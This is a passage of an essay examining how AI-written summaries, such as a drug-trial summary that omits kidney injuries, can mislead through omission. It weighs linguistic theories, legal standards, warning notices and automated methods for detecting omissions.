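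Some theories locate meaning partly in how hearers respond. In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) classify ways generated text can harm social groups, such as by stereotyping or erasing them. They base the meaning of a system's output on uptake, or what hearers take the words to be doing, so they don't need to attribute intentions to the system. This makes sense for studying harm. A summary of a town's history that never mentions its Roma residents does damage if readers conclude that there were none, whether or not the system intended it.

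But a summary can contribute to harm without conveying what the reader inferred. The careless reader might take the drug for her headaches and suffer a kidney injury. The summary would have helped to cause the injury, but it would not have conveyed that the drug treats headaches.

The linguists Chi-Hé Elder and Michael Haugh treat meaning as something that people work out together in conversation, so an early misunderstanding doesn't have to settle what the exchange meant. Donald could have asked Rita, "So he's not much of a philosopher?" and she would have corrected him. A patient talking to a chatbot can ask a similar question if she thinks of it, but a patient reading a printed summary can't.

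Commitment-based theories offer a better way to allow for misunderstanding. The linguist Bart Geurts, in *Communication as Commitment Sharing* (2019), explains communication by what speakers commit themselves to rather than by their private intentions. People can take on commitments they never thought about. Someone who signs a lease without reading it still owes the rent on the date it gives. A hearer can also be wrong about a commitment, as when a tenant skims his lease and wrongly concludes that the rent includes heating.

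This supports the reply that what counts is what a reader is entitled to infer, not what she does infer. The careless reader wasn't entitled to her conclusion, but the patient arguably was entitled to theirs.

But "entitled" can mean either that the reader has good enough evidence to believe something or that she may hold somebody to it. If the hospital has promised that its summaries mention every serious side effect, the informed reader may complain when a summary omits one, even though she knew better than to believe the promise. By contrast, the department that read Felix's letter had good evidence for its conclusion but couldn't fairly accuse the professor of breaking her word. A commitment theory explains when readers may hold somebody to a message. For the drug summary, that again depends on what the hospital vouched for.

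In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wayne Davis raises another problem for entitlement. Someone who says "I ate some of the cookies" could properly mean that he didn't eat them all, that he doesn't know whether he did, or, as an understatement, that he did. His hearers don't have to suppose any particular one of these. Silence about kidneys is at least as open to interpretation, and the patient can't take it as good news without the competence assumption.

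### Can a kind of text carry an implication?

Conventions might settle what was conveyed better than entitlement does, because a convention can attach a message to words regardless of what the speaker has in mind. Davis distinguishes what speakers implicate from what sentences implicate. English speakers regularly use "Some athletes smoke" to convey that not all athletes do, so on his view the sentence has that implicature even when a particular speaker doesn't intend it. A speaker who didn't know about this practice would be likely to mislead people.

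In at least one clear kind of case, a program can produce a false implicature without intending anything. Suppose all 400 patients in a trial had headaches and the program wrote "Some patients had headaches." The sentence would be true, but by convention it would suggest that some patients didn't have headaches. We could recognize that suggestion without finding out what the program meant, just as we can understand the word "headaches" without finding out what the program meant by it.

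The notes to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry give Davis's definition of a sentence implicature. It requires a distinctive form of sentence and a rule that maps any sentence of that form to its implicature. For "some", the rule maps "Some A are B" to "Not all A are B". Speakers must also conventionally use sentences of that form to convey what the rule gives.

The missing kidney injuries don't fit this definition, because no form of words conventionally conveys that there were none. "Some patients had headaches" doesn't conventionally mean that nobody's kidneys failed. Davis himself excludes a similar case, damning with faint praise, as in Grice's reference letter. He regards it as a common and socially useful practice, but says it doesn't give rise to sentence implicatures because it isn't tied to any particular form of sentence.

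We could extend his idea from sentences to kinds of text. The form would be "summary of a drug trial", and the rule would be that any such summary conveys that the trial found no serious side effects except those the summary mentions. This is consistent with the idea of a convention, and a railway timetable already works similarly. Colonna Dahlman (2021) makes a related proposal about individual speakers in *The non-saying of what should have been said*. She argues that when a speaker implicates something by openly breaking a maxim, the implicature depends partly on the speaker not saying what would normally have been said in that context.

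Her proposal suits the reference letter, where everyone can see what is missing. The extension needs an established view of what a text of that kind normally includes. Timetables have one, but it is doubtful that summaries of drug trials do. Only 26% of the 200 trial abstracts in the study of 13 models covered adverse effects. Some of the other trials may have had none to report, but a reader who assumed that was true of all of them would be relying on a practice that the abstracts' authors didn't clearly follow.

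Patients may still expect summaries to mention serious harms, but that expectation alone doesn't establish a convention. Davis describes conventions as common practices that serve a social interest and perpetuate themselves, for instance because people follow precedent. If writers don't regularly mention every serious harm, readers who believe they do are mistaken about writers' practice.

Programs could also weaken an existing convention. Suppose doctors' summaries mention a serious side effect 95% of the time when there is one, and programs' summaries do so 60% of the time. If every summary came from a doctor, a reader who began with a 20% estimate should lower it to about 1.2% when a summary mentioned none. If half came from programs and she couldn't tell which, the average rate would be 77.5%, and her estimate should fall only to about 5.3%. Doctors' omissions would therefore become less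 informative to her even if doctors kept to their practice.

### How the law chooses a reader

American law often decides cases like these by how a reasonable reader would understand the text. The US Federal Trade Commission polices deceptive advertising. Under its *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983), a representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The Commission doesn't have to show that the advertiser intended to deceive anyone.

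This protects advertisers from careless readers. The statement repeats the Commission's observation in an earlier case that a few people may believe all Danish pastry comes from Denmark, but that this doesn't make it deceptive to sell Danish pastry made in America. But if an advertisement conveys two meanings to reasonable consumers and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one.

When a seller targets a particular group, the Commission also asks how a reasonable member of that group would react. The statement gives the example of terminally ill people, who may be especially susceptible to exaggerated claims about cures. This is a sensible answer to the question Felix's letter raised. We would ask how a reasonable patient, rather than a typical reader, would understand the two sentences about blood pressure if she read them while deciding whether to take the drug.

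Intention still plays a small part. The Commission presumes that a reading is reasonable if the seller intended to convey it. So evidence of intention can count against a seller, but a lack of intention is no defence.

Courts are more cautious about silence. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners* (2024), investors sued a company whose subsidiary stored fuel oil. They complained that the company hadn't discussed the threat to its business from an upcoming international limit on sulphur in ships' fuel. The securities rule they sued under forbids making untrue statements or leaving out facts needed to keep the statements made from being misleading.

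The Supreme Court held unanimously that this rule covers half-truths but not pure omissions. A half-truth is a true statement that misleads because it leaves out a critical qualification. In a pure omission, the speaker says nothing, in circumstances that give the silence no particular meaning. Justice Sotomayor compared a child who doesn't tell his parents that he ate a whole cake with one who tells them that he had dessert. The ruling applies only to this rule, and a company can still be liable under other laws for failing to disclose what it must.

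If the hospital had sent the patient no summary, that would be like the child's silence about the cake. The sentence about headaches is more like "I had dessert", because it reports only some of the side effects. The blood-pressure sentence alone would be a harder case. It doesn't mention side effects, but if it appeared under the heading "Summary of the trial", a court might ask whether the heading was misleading. The legal distinction is therefore close to the one made by readers, who seem to infer more from silence about kidneys when a summary mentions headaches.

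These rules determine who is liable, not what words mean, and lawmakers can choose a different standard for a different purpose. Kasmirli discusses the perjury case of film producer Samuel Bronston. At a bankruptcy hearing in 1966, a lawyer asked him whether he had ever had an account in a Swiss bank. He replied that his company had held one in Zurich for about six months. This was true, but he had also held a personal account in Geneva for nearly five years. A jury convicted him.

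The Supreme Court reversed the conviction in 1973. It accepted that his answer implied he'd had no personal account, but held that the perjury statute didn't cover true statements with false implications. In its view, the questioner was responsible for dealing with an evasive answer.

That makes some sense in a courtroom. The lawyer had asked about Bronston and heard about his company, so he could have noticed the mismatch and asked again. The patient hasn't asked about kidneys, and she can't tell from the two sentences that she should.

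## How a false implication can be cancelled or detected

Bronston's questioner could have asked again, but the patient doesn't know there is anything to ask. Someone else has to cancel the implication before she draws the inference, or find the omission before the summary reaches her.

Added words or a suitable context can stop the patient from assuming that their kidneys are healthy because the summary doesn't mention them, even if nobody implied anything in Grice's sense.

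Cancelling the implication through context, such as the heading "Common side effects", takes less effort than adding a sentence, but it works only for readers who see the heading. If the patient's doctor copies the two sentences into an email without it, the implication returns. An added sentence can also be lost when one program summarizes another's output. In the fuel-depot example, if each of the three rounds of summarizing kept the notice with probability 0.7, it would reach the manager only 34% of the time.

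### Warnings that cancel too little or too much

The warning "AI can make mistakes" gives the patient a reason to doubt what is in the summary. She might wonder whether blood pressure fell by 9 points. If she asks a nurse to check both sentences against the trial report, the nurse will confirm them, and the patient may become more confident that the drug is harmless than she was before the warning.

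Leaving out a kidney injury is also a mistake in a broad sense, but the patient has to think of that herself. She can accept the warning and still believe that the program sometimes gets a number wrong but would have mentioned a hospital admission. Reiter describes a test of language models on medical cases in which 23% of cases drew responses that could cause serious harm, and 76% of those responses were omissions. A patient who took the warning to be about false statements would have been on guard against only about a quarter of the harmful responses.

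The notice "This summary may omit anything" has the opposite fault. If the patient takes it literally, she learns nothing from an omission, and her estimate of a serious side effect should stay at 20%. But if the program mentions serious side effects 60% of the time when there are any, her estimate should fall to 9.1%, so the notice leads her to ignore evidence. The notice would be equally true of a program that mentions them 95% of the time, so it can't help her tell a good summarizer from a poor one. To be safe, she would have to read the whole report, which would make the summary unnecessary.

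A hospital that had tested its program could write instead, "In tests, these summaries left out 4 in 10 serious side effects." She could use that rate to judge how much to infer when the summary doesn't mention a serious side effect, provided the hospital tested the program on reports like this one.

### More specific remedies

The original summary is 12 words long. The table shows how a writer could change it, with the total length of each version.

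| Remedy | Change to the summary | Total words |
|---|---|---|
| State the selection rule | Add "This summary lists only side effects that affected at least 5% of patients." | 25 |
| Give counts | Replace the second sentence with "Of 400 patients, 48 had headaches." | 14 |
| List the topics left out | Add "Not covered: hospital admissions, dosage, trial design." | 19 |
| Answer a fixed question | Add "Any serious harm? Yes, three patients went to hospital with kidney injuries." | 24 |

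Stating the selection rule cancels the implication about rare events. A careful reader can see that the summary would have left out an event that affected three patients out of 400, which is less than 1%. But she has to realize that the worst side effects are often rare, and that a rule based on frequency excludes the ones she most needs to know about. The notice is also false if the summary breaks the rule, and telling a program to follow the rule doesn't guarantee that it will. In Peters and Chin-Yee's experiment, for example, asking for accuracy made most models generalize more.

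Counts add only two words, and they save readers from guessing what "some" means. They are most useful in summaries of many documents, where "80 of 200 buyers reported battery failure" would have given the shopper the right proportion. But counts don't reveal the omitted kidney injuries, and an exact figure for headaches may even make that omission more misleading, because the summary looks more thorough.

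A list of missing topics gives the patient something to ask about, but the list may look complete. If the program left hospital admissions out of both the summary and the list, the patient would have more reason to think there were none than if there had been no list. No program can list a topic from a page it never received. Some readers may also take "Not covered: hospital admissions" as a hint of bad news, like the silence in Grice's reference letter, even when the report describes no admissions.

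The fixed question removes the omission. If every summary includes an answer to it, with "No" where the report rules out serious harm, the patient doesn't have to interpret silence, and she will notice if the answer is missing. But if the program never received the page about kidneys, a forced choice between "Yes" and "No" could produce a false "No", which would reassure her even more than a misleading omission. At least a checker could then find the error by comparing the answer with the report. Allowing a third answer, "Not stated in the pages supplied", would reduce the risk. However, the questions protect her only on matters that somebody thought to include, and a patient who is pregnant or drives for a living may need different ones.

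Adding 12 or 13 words doubles the length of the drug summary but would lengthen a 200-word summary by only about 6%. A notice that states the selection rule doesn't get longer with the source, as a list of missing topics does. If the word limit is strict, any notice leaves less room for facts, and it may be better to choose different facts instead. "The drug lowered blood pressure by 9 points. Three patients had kidney injuries" is 13 words, one more than the original. Few readers would conclude from it that nobody had headaches, since headaches matter less than either fact it mentions.

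Drug advertisements have long had to fit risks into short texts. American rules for broadcast advertisements require a "major statement" of the main risks and "adequate provision", which means telling people where to find the full information. *Fair Balance and Adequate Provision in Direct-to-Consumer Prescription Drug Online Banner Advertisements* reports that online banners largely met both requirements but gave risks too little space relative to benefits in the main part of the advertisement. Many banners put the risks in a small box that readers had to scroll through or that scrolled quickly on its own. A link from the drug summary to the full report could fail in the same way, because a patient who already feels reassured has little reason to click it.

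### How readers might respond to a notice

A label showing that a program wrote the summary might not make the patient more cautious. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), readers couldn't reliably tell whether a person or a language model had written an abstract. Disclosing a model's involvement raised their trust, even when the model had written the whole abstract. However, the experiment didn't study omissions, and people who read research abstracts may differ from patients.

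An experiment on drug websites offers a model for testing notices about omissions. In *Testimonials and Informational Videos on Branded Prescription Drug Websites*, Sullivan, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned 1,055 people with high blood pressure and 1,070 with acid reflux to one of ten websites for fictitious drugs. The websites differed in the type of video and whether it included risks. The researchers then asked participants what they knew and thought about the drug. Because the drugs were fictitious, nobody could already know their side effects.

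Researchers could similarly show people with high blood pressure one version of the drug summary each, and ask what they think the trial report contained. The best notice would make readers' estimates accurate, not make readers as worried as possible. For the program with the 60% rate, a good notice should bring their estimates down from 20% to about 9%. The notice would have cancelled too little if their estimates fell to 1%, and too much if they stayed at 20%.

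### Checking a summary against a list of facts

A hospital could also look for omissions before it sends the summary. FineSurE, a method that Song, Su and colleagues (2024), in *FineSurE*, tested mainly on news, works in three steps:

1. Somebody draws up a list of key facts from the source, each a short sentence with a single piece of information.
2. A language model decides whether each key fact follows from the summary, and from which sentences.
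3. The completeness score is the number of key facts found, divided by the number on the list.

If the list for the drug trial contains the fall in blood pressure, the headaches and the kidney admissions, the summary scores 2/3.

The scores had a correlation of 0.688 with human judgments of completeness when people wrote the key facts and 0.571 when GPT-4 wrote them, where 1 would be perfect agreement. G-Eval, in which a model rates a summary without a list of facts, had a much lower correlation of 0.314. Song and colleagues think people are best placed to write the list, because they know what matters in fields such as medicine. But a list written for the statistician might omit the kidney injuries, and the summary would then score 100%. FineSurE also gives every key fact the same weight, so leaving out the kidney injuries lowers the score no more than leaving out the headaches.

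*MED-OMIT* (Schumacher, 2024) addresses the second problem by weighting facts. The method finds facts from a doctor-patient conversation that are missing from a note, then measures how much each one matters to a simulated diagnosis. A missing symptom that would have changed the list of likely illnesses counts for more than one that wouldn't.

One way to look for omissions is to give a model the source and the summary and ask whether anything is missing. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested this on notes of medical consultations in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. They checked the notes against the transcripts, then made a flawed copy of each by removing, adding or altering one fact. They then had a model judge the notes using eight designs. Some designs asked only whether the transcript supported the note, while others also asked whether the note was complete.

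The model scored flawed notes below the originals in 79% to 94% of pairs when the flaw was added or altered content, counting ties as half. When the flaw was a missing fact, it did so in only 50% to 63% of pairs, and guessing would give 50%. A hospital would have to judge one note at a time, and under that condition none of the designs detected omissions with a false-alarm rate low enough to be usable. Rewording the question or asking it eight times barely helped.

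Listing the facts in the transcript and then checking whether each one was in the note helped. This caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete ones. A version that did everything in a single prompt, with more room for reasoning, caught more, but still only 36.9%, and wrongly flagged 6.2%. Both versions also performed poorly when the note mentioned the missing fact elsewhere. The study comes from Composo, a company that runs such automated evaluations, and nobody outside it seems to have repeated the tests.

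Fox and colleagues suggest that an open question doesn't specify what the model should look for, which is another argument for fixed questions such as "Does the summary mention any hospital admissions?"

The list still has to be sensible. A cruder list of about 62 facts per consultation flagged 98.7% of the complete notes, because no real note contains that many.

### Starting from the source

Other methods start from the source and check whether the summary reflects each part of it. EmbedKDECheck, which Oukelmoun and colleagues proposed in 2025, converts pieces of both texts into points in a mathematical space, where pieces with similar meanings lie close together. According to Lin and colleagues, it then estimates how densely the summary's points cover each region and flags parts of the source in regions with few summary points. The passage about kidney admissions would probably be some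 distance from both sentences of the drug summary. The method takes little compute, but it doesn't consider importance, so it might flag a passage about the trial's funding just as readily.

COVERAGE-TRACE, the method from Karkehabadi and colleagues, tests one fact at a time by changing it in the source. To test for the kidney injuries, we could edit the trial report so that the three patients went to hospital with broken wrists. A language model then calculates how likely it would be to write the existing summary, word for word, from each version of the report:

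effect = ℓ(summary | original report) − ℓ(summary | edited report)

Here ℓ is the average log probability that the model gives to each token of the summary. If the summary mentions kidney injuries, it should be much less likely given the edited report, so the effect will be large. The two-sentence summary should be about equally likely given either report, and a small effect is evidence of an omission. The method averages the effect over up to three edits, in case one is unusual.

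Karkehabadi and colleagues tried this on 80 pairs of meeting summaries. In each pair, one summary included a particular detail and the other omitted it. In one pair, "nearly three quarters" of primary schools became "a large share". They measured how often the method would rate a randomly chosen summary with an omission as more suspicious than one without, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored between 0.764 and 0.825 with four models. The best method that used only the text scored 0.640, and their English adaptation of EmbedKDECheck scored 0.501. The last result may be weak evidence about the original, which its developers designed for medical summaries and not for small changes of wording.

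The effect seemed to depend on changing the right fact. Edits from other examples gave scores close to chance, as did deleting an unrelated passage. Deleting the target fact worked about as well as replacing it.

But the method also reacted to wording. In one example, changing "simple" to "straightforward" in the source made the summary with the detail look like the one without it. When Karkehabadi and colleagues subtracted the effect of such harmless rewording, the scores fell to between 0.591 and 0.624. A weak score therefore can't show whether a summary left out the kidney injuries or described them in different words. The method also needs access to a model's token probabilities, and somebody has to choose which facts to test.

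### Learning importance from old summaries

OmitEHR, the system that Lin and colleagues built for hospital records, tries to make that choice automatically. They trained a model on the notes from thousands of past admissions, together with the summaries that doctors had written of them, so that it learned which sentences doctors tend to use. For a new patient, the system works as follows:

1. It scores each sentence in the record for how likely a doctor would be to include its content.
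2. It keeps the 100 sentences with the highest scores.
3. A language model checks whether the new summary covers each of the 100.
4. The system shows a reviewer the important sentences that the summary doesn't cover, with the highest-scoring first.

The limit of 100 keeps the time under 20 seconds and the cost between 3 and 13 US cents per summary. Reviewers also have a limit, which was ten suspected omissions per summary in the test with two doctors. Both doctors confirmed 28.4% of these, and at least one doctor confirmed about twice as many. When a general language model scored importance instead, both confirmed only 6.8%. So the old summaries contained useful information about what doctors consider important, though the two doctors often disagreed.

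These figures show how many of the alarms were correct, but not how many omissions the system missed, because counting those would have meant reading entire records of about 580 sentences each. Some indirect evidence suggests that the limit matters. By the system's own labels, the average test record had about 220 sentences worth including, and the top 100 contained on average only 52% of a record's important sentences. Many of the rest may repeat the same facts, but they could include the only mention of a kidney injury.

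Doctors' summaries also have gaps, which a model trained on them may learn to treat as normal. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinicians' notes from public collections with transcripts of the consultations, and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. In the larger of the two collections, missing facts made up 56% of the discrepancies. The notes covered single consultations, so hospital summaries may be better or worse.

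The doctors were also writing for other doctors. OmitEHR therefore measures how far a program's summary departs from doctors' usual practice, which is close to what the convention view requires. An omission the system flags is likely to mislead a doctor who expects that practice, but a patient may expect something else.

### Telling a misleading omission from a harmless one

All these methods look for omissions, but an omission creates a false implicature only if readers would have expected the summary to mention the missing fact, given what else it included and what they wanted to know. Three versions of the drug summary, all of which omit the kidney injuries, show the difference between an omission and a false implicature.

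| Version | Key facts included | Does it suggest there was no serious harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Both sentences | 2 of 3 | Yes |
| The blood-pressure sentence alone | 1 of 3 | Only weakly |
| Both sentences, plus "Serious adverse events are not covered here" | 2 of 3 | No |

FineSurE would give the most misleading version twice the score of the version with only the blood-pressure result, because mentioning headaches makes a summary more complete. It would also score the version that cancels the implication the same as the one that doesn't. COVERAGE-TRACE and OmitEHR could flag the kidney injuries in all three, but neither checks what a reader would conclude.

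A checker that looks for a mention of the battery can pass "Some buyers had battery problems", even though the sentence omits the fact that 80 of 200 buyers complained.

A test for false implicature could use one of these methods to find candidates and then add readers. The earlier proposal to compare people's estimates with and without the summary could become a routine check:

1. A detector lists facts that are in the source but not in the summary.
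2. The testers choose readers like the intended ones and give them a purpose, such as deciding whether to take the drug.
3. One group estimates how likely the report of such a trial is to contain each fact. Another group does the same after reading the summary with its headings and notices.
4. The testers flag a fact if reading the summary lowers the estimate and the fact would matter to the decision.

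The questions should also cover things the report doesn't contain, such as strokes or liver damage, so that a question about kidneys doesn't give the answer away. A simple score for each missing fact is

importance × (estimate without the summary − estimate after reading it)

As an invented example, suppose the first group puts the chance of a serious side effect at 20%. If readers of both sentences put it at 5%, the difference is 15 percentage points. If readers of the blood-pressure sentence alone put it at 16%, the difference is 4 points. If the notice about serious adverse events keeps readers' estimate at 20%, the difference is zero. The importance weight could come from asking readers whether knowing the fact would change their decision, much as MED-OMIT asks whether it would change a diagnosis.

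The same test could catch the battery problem if people estimated how many of the 200 reviews complained about the battery, since "some" might lead them to guess fewer than 80 even though the summary mentions the topic. To do this, the testers would have to include facts that the summary covers vaguely as well as those it leaves out.

Asking groups of patients about every summary would be too slow for a hospital. A language model that saw only the summary and a description of the reader could stand in for the patients, but Ginige Batlle and Rohde's results suggest that models don't draw such inferences quite as people do. So the hospital would first need to compare the model's estimates with patients' estimates on a sample of summaries, and repeat the comparison when it changed the summarizer or the notice.
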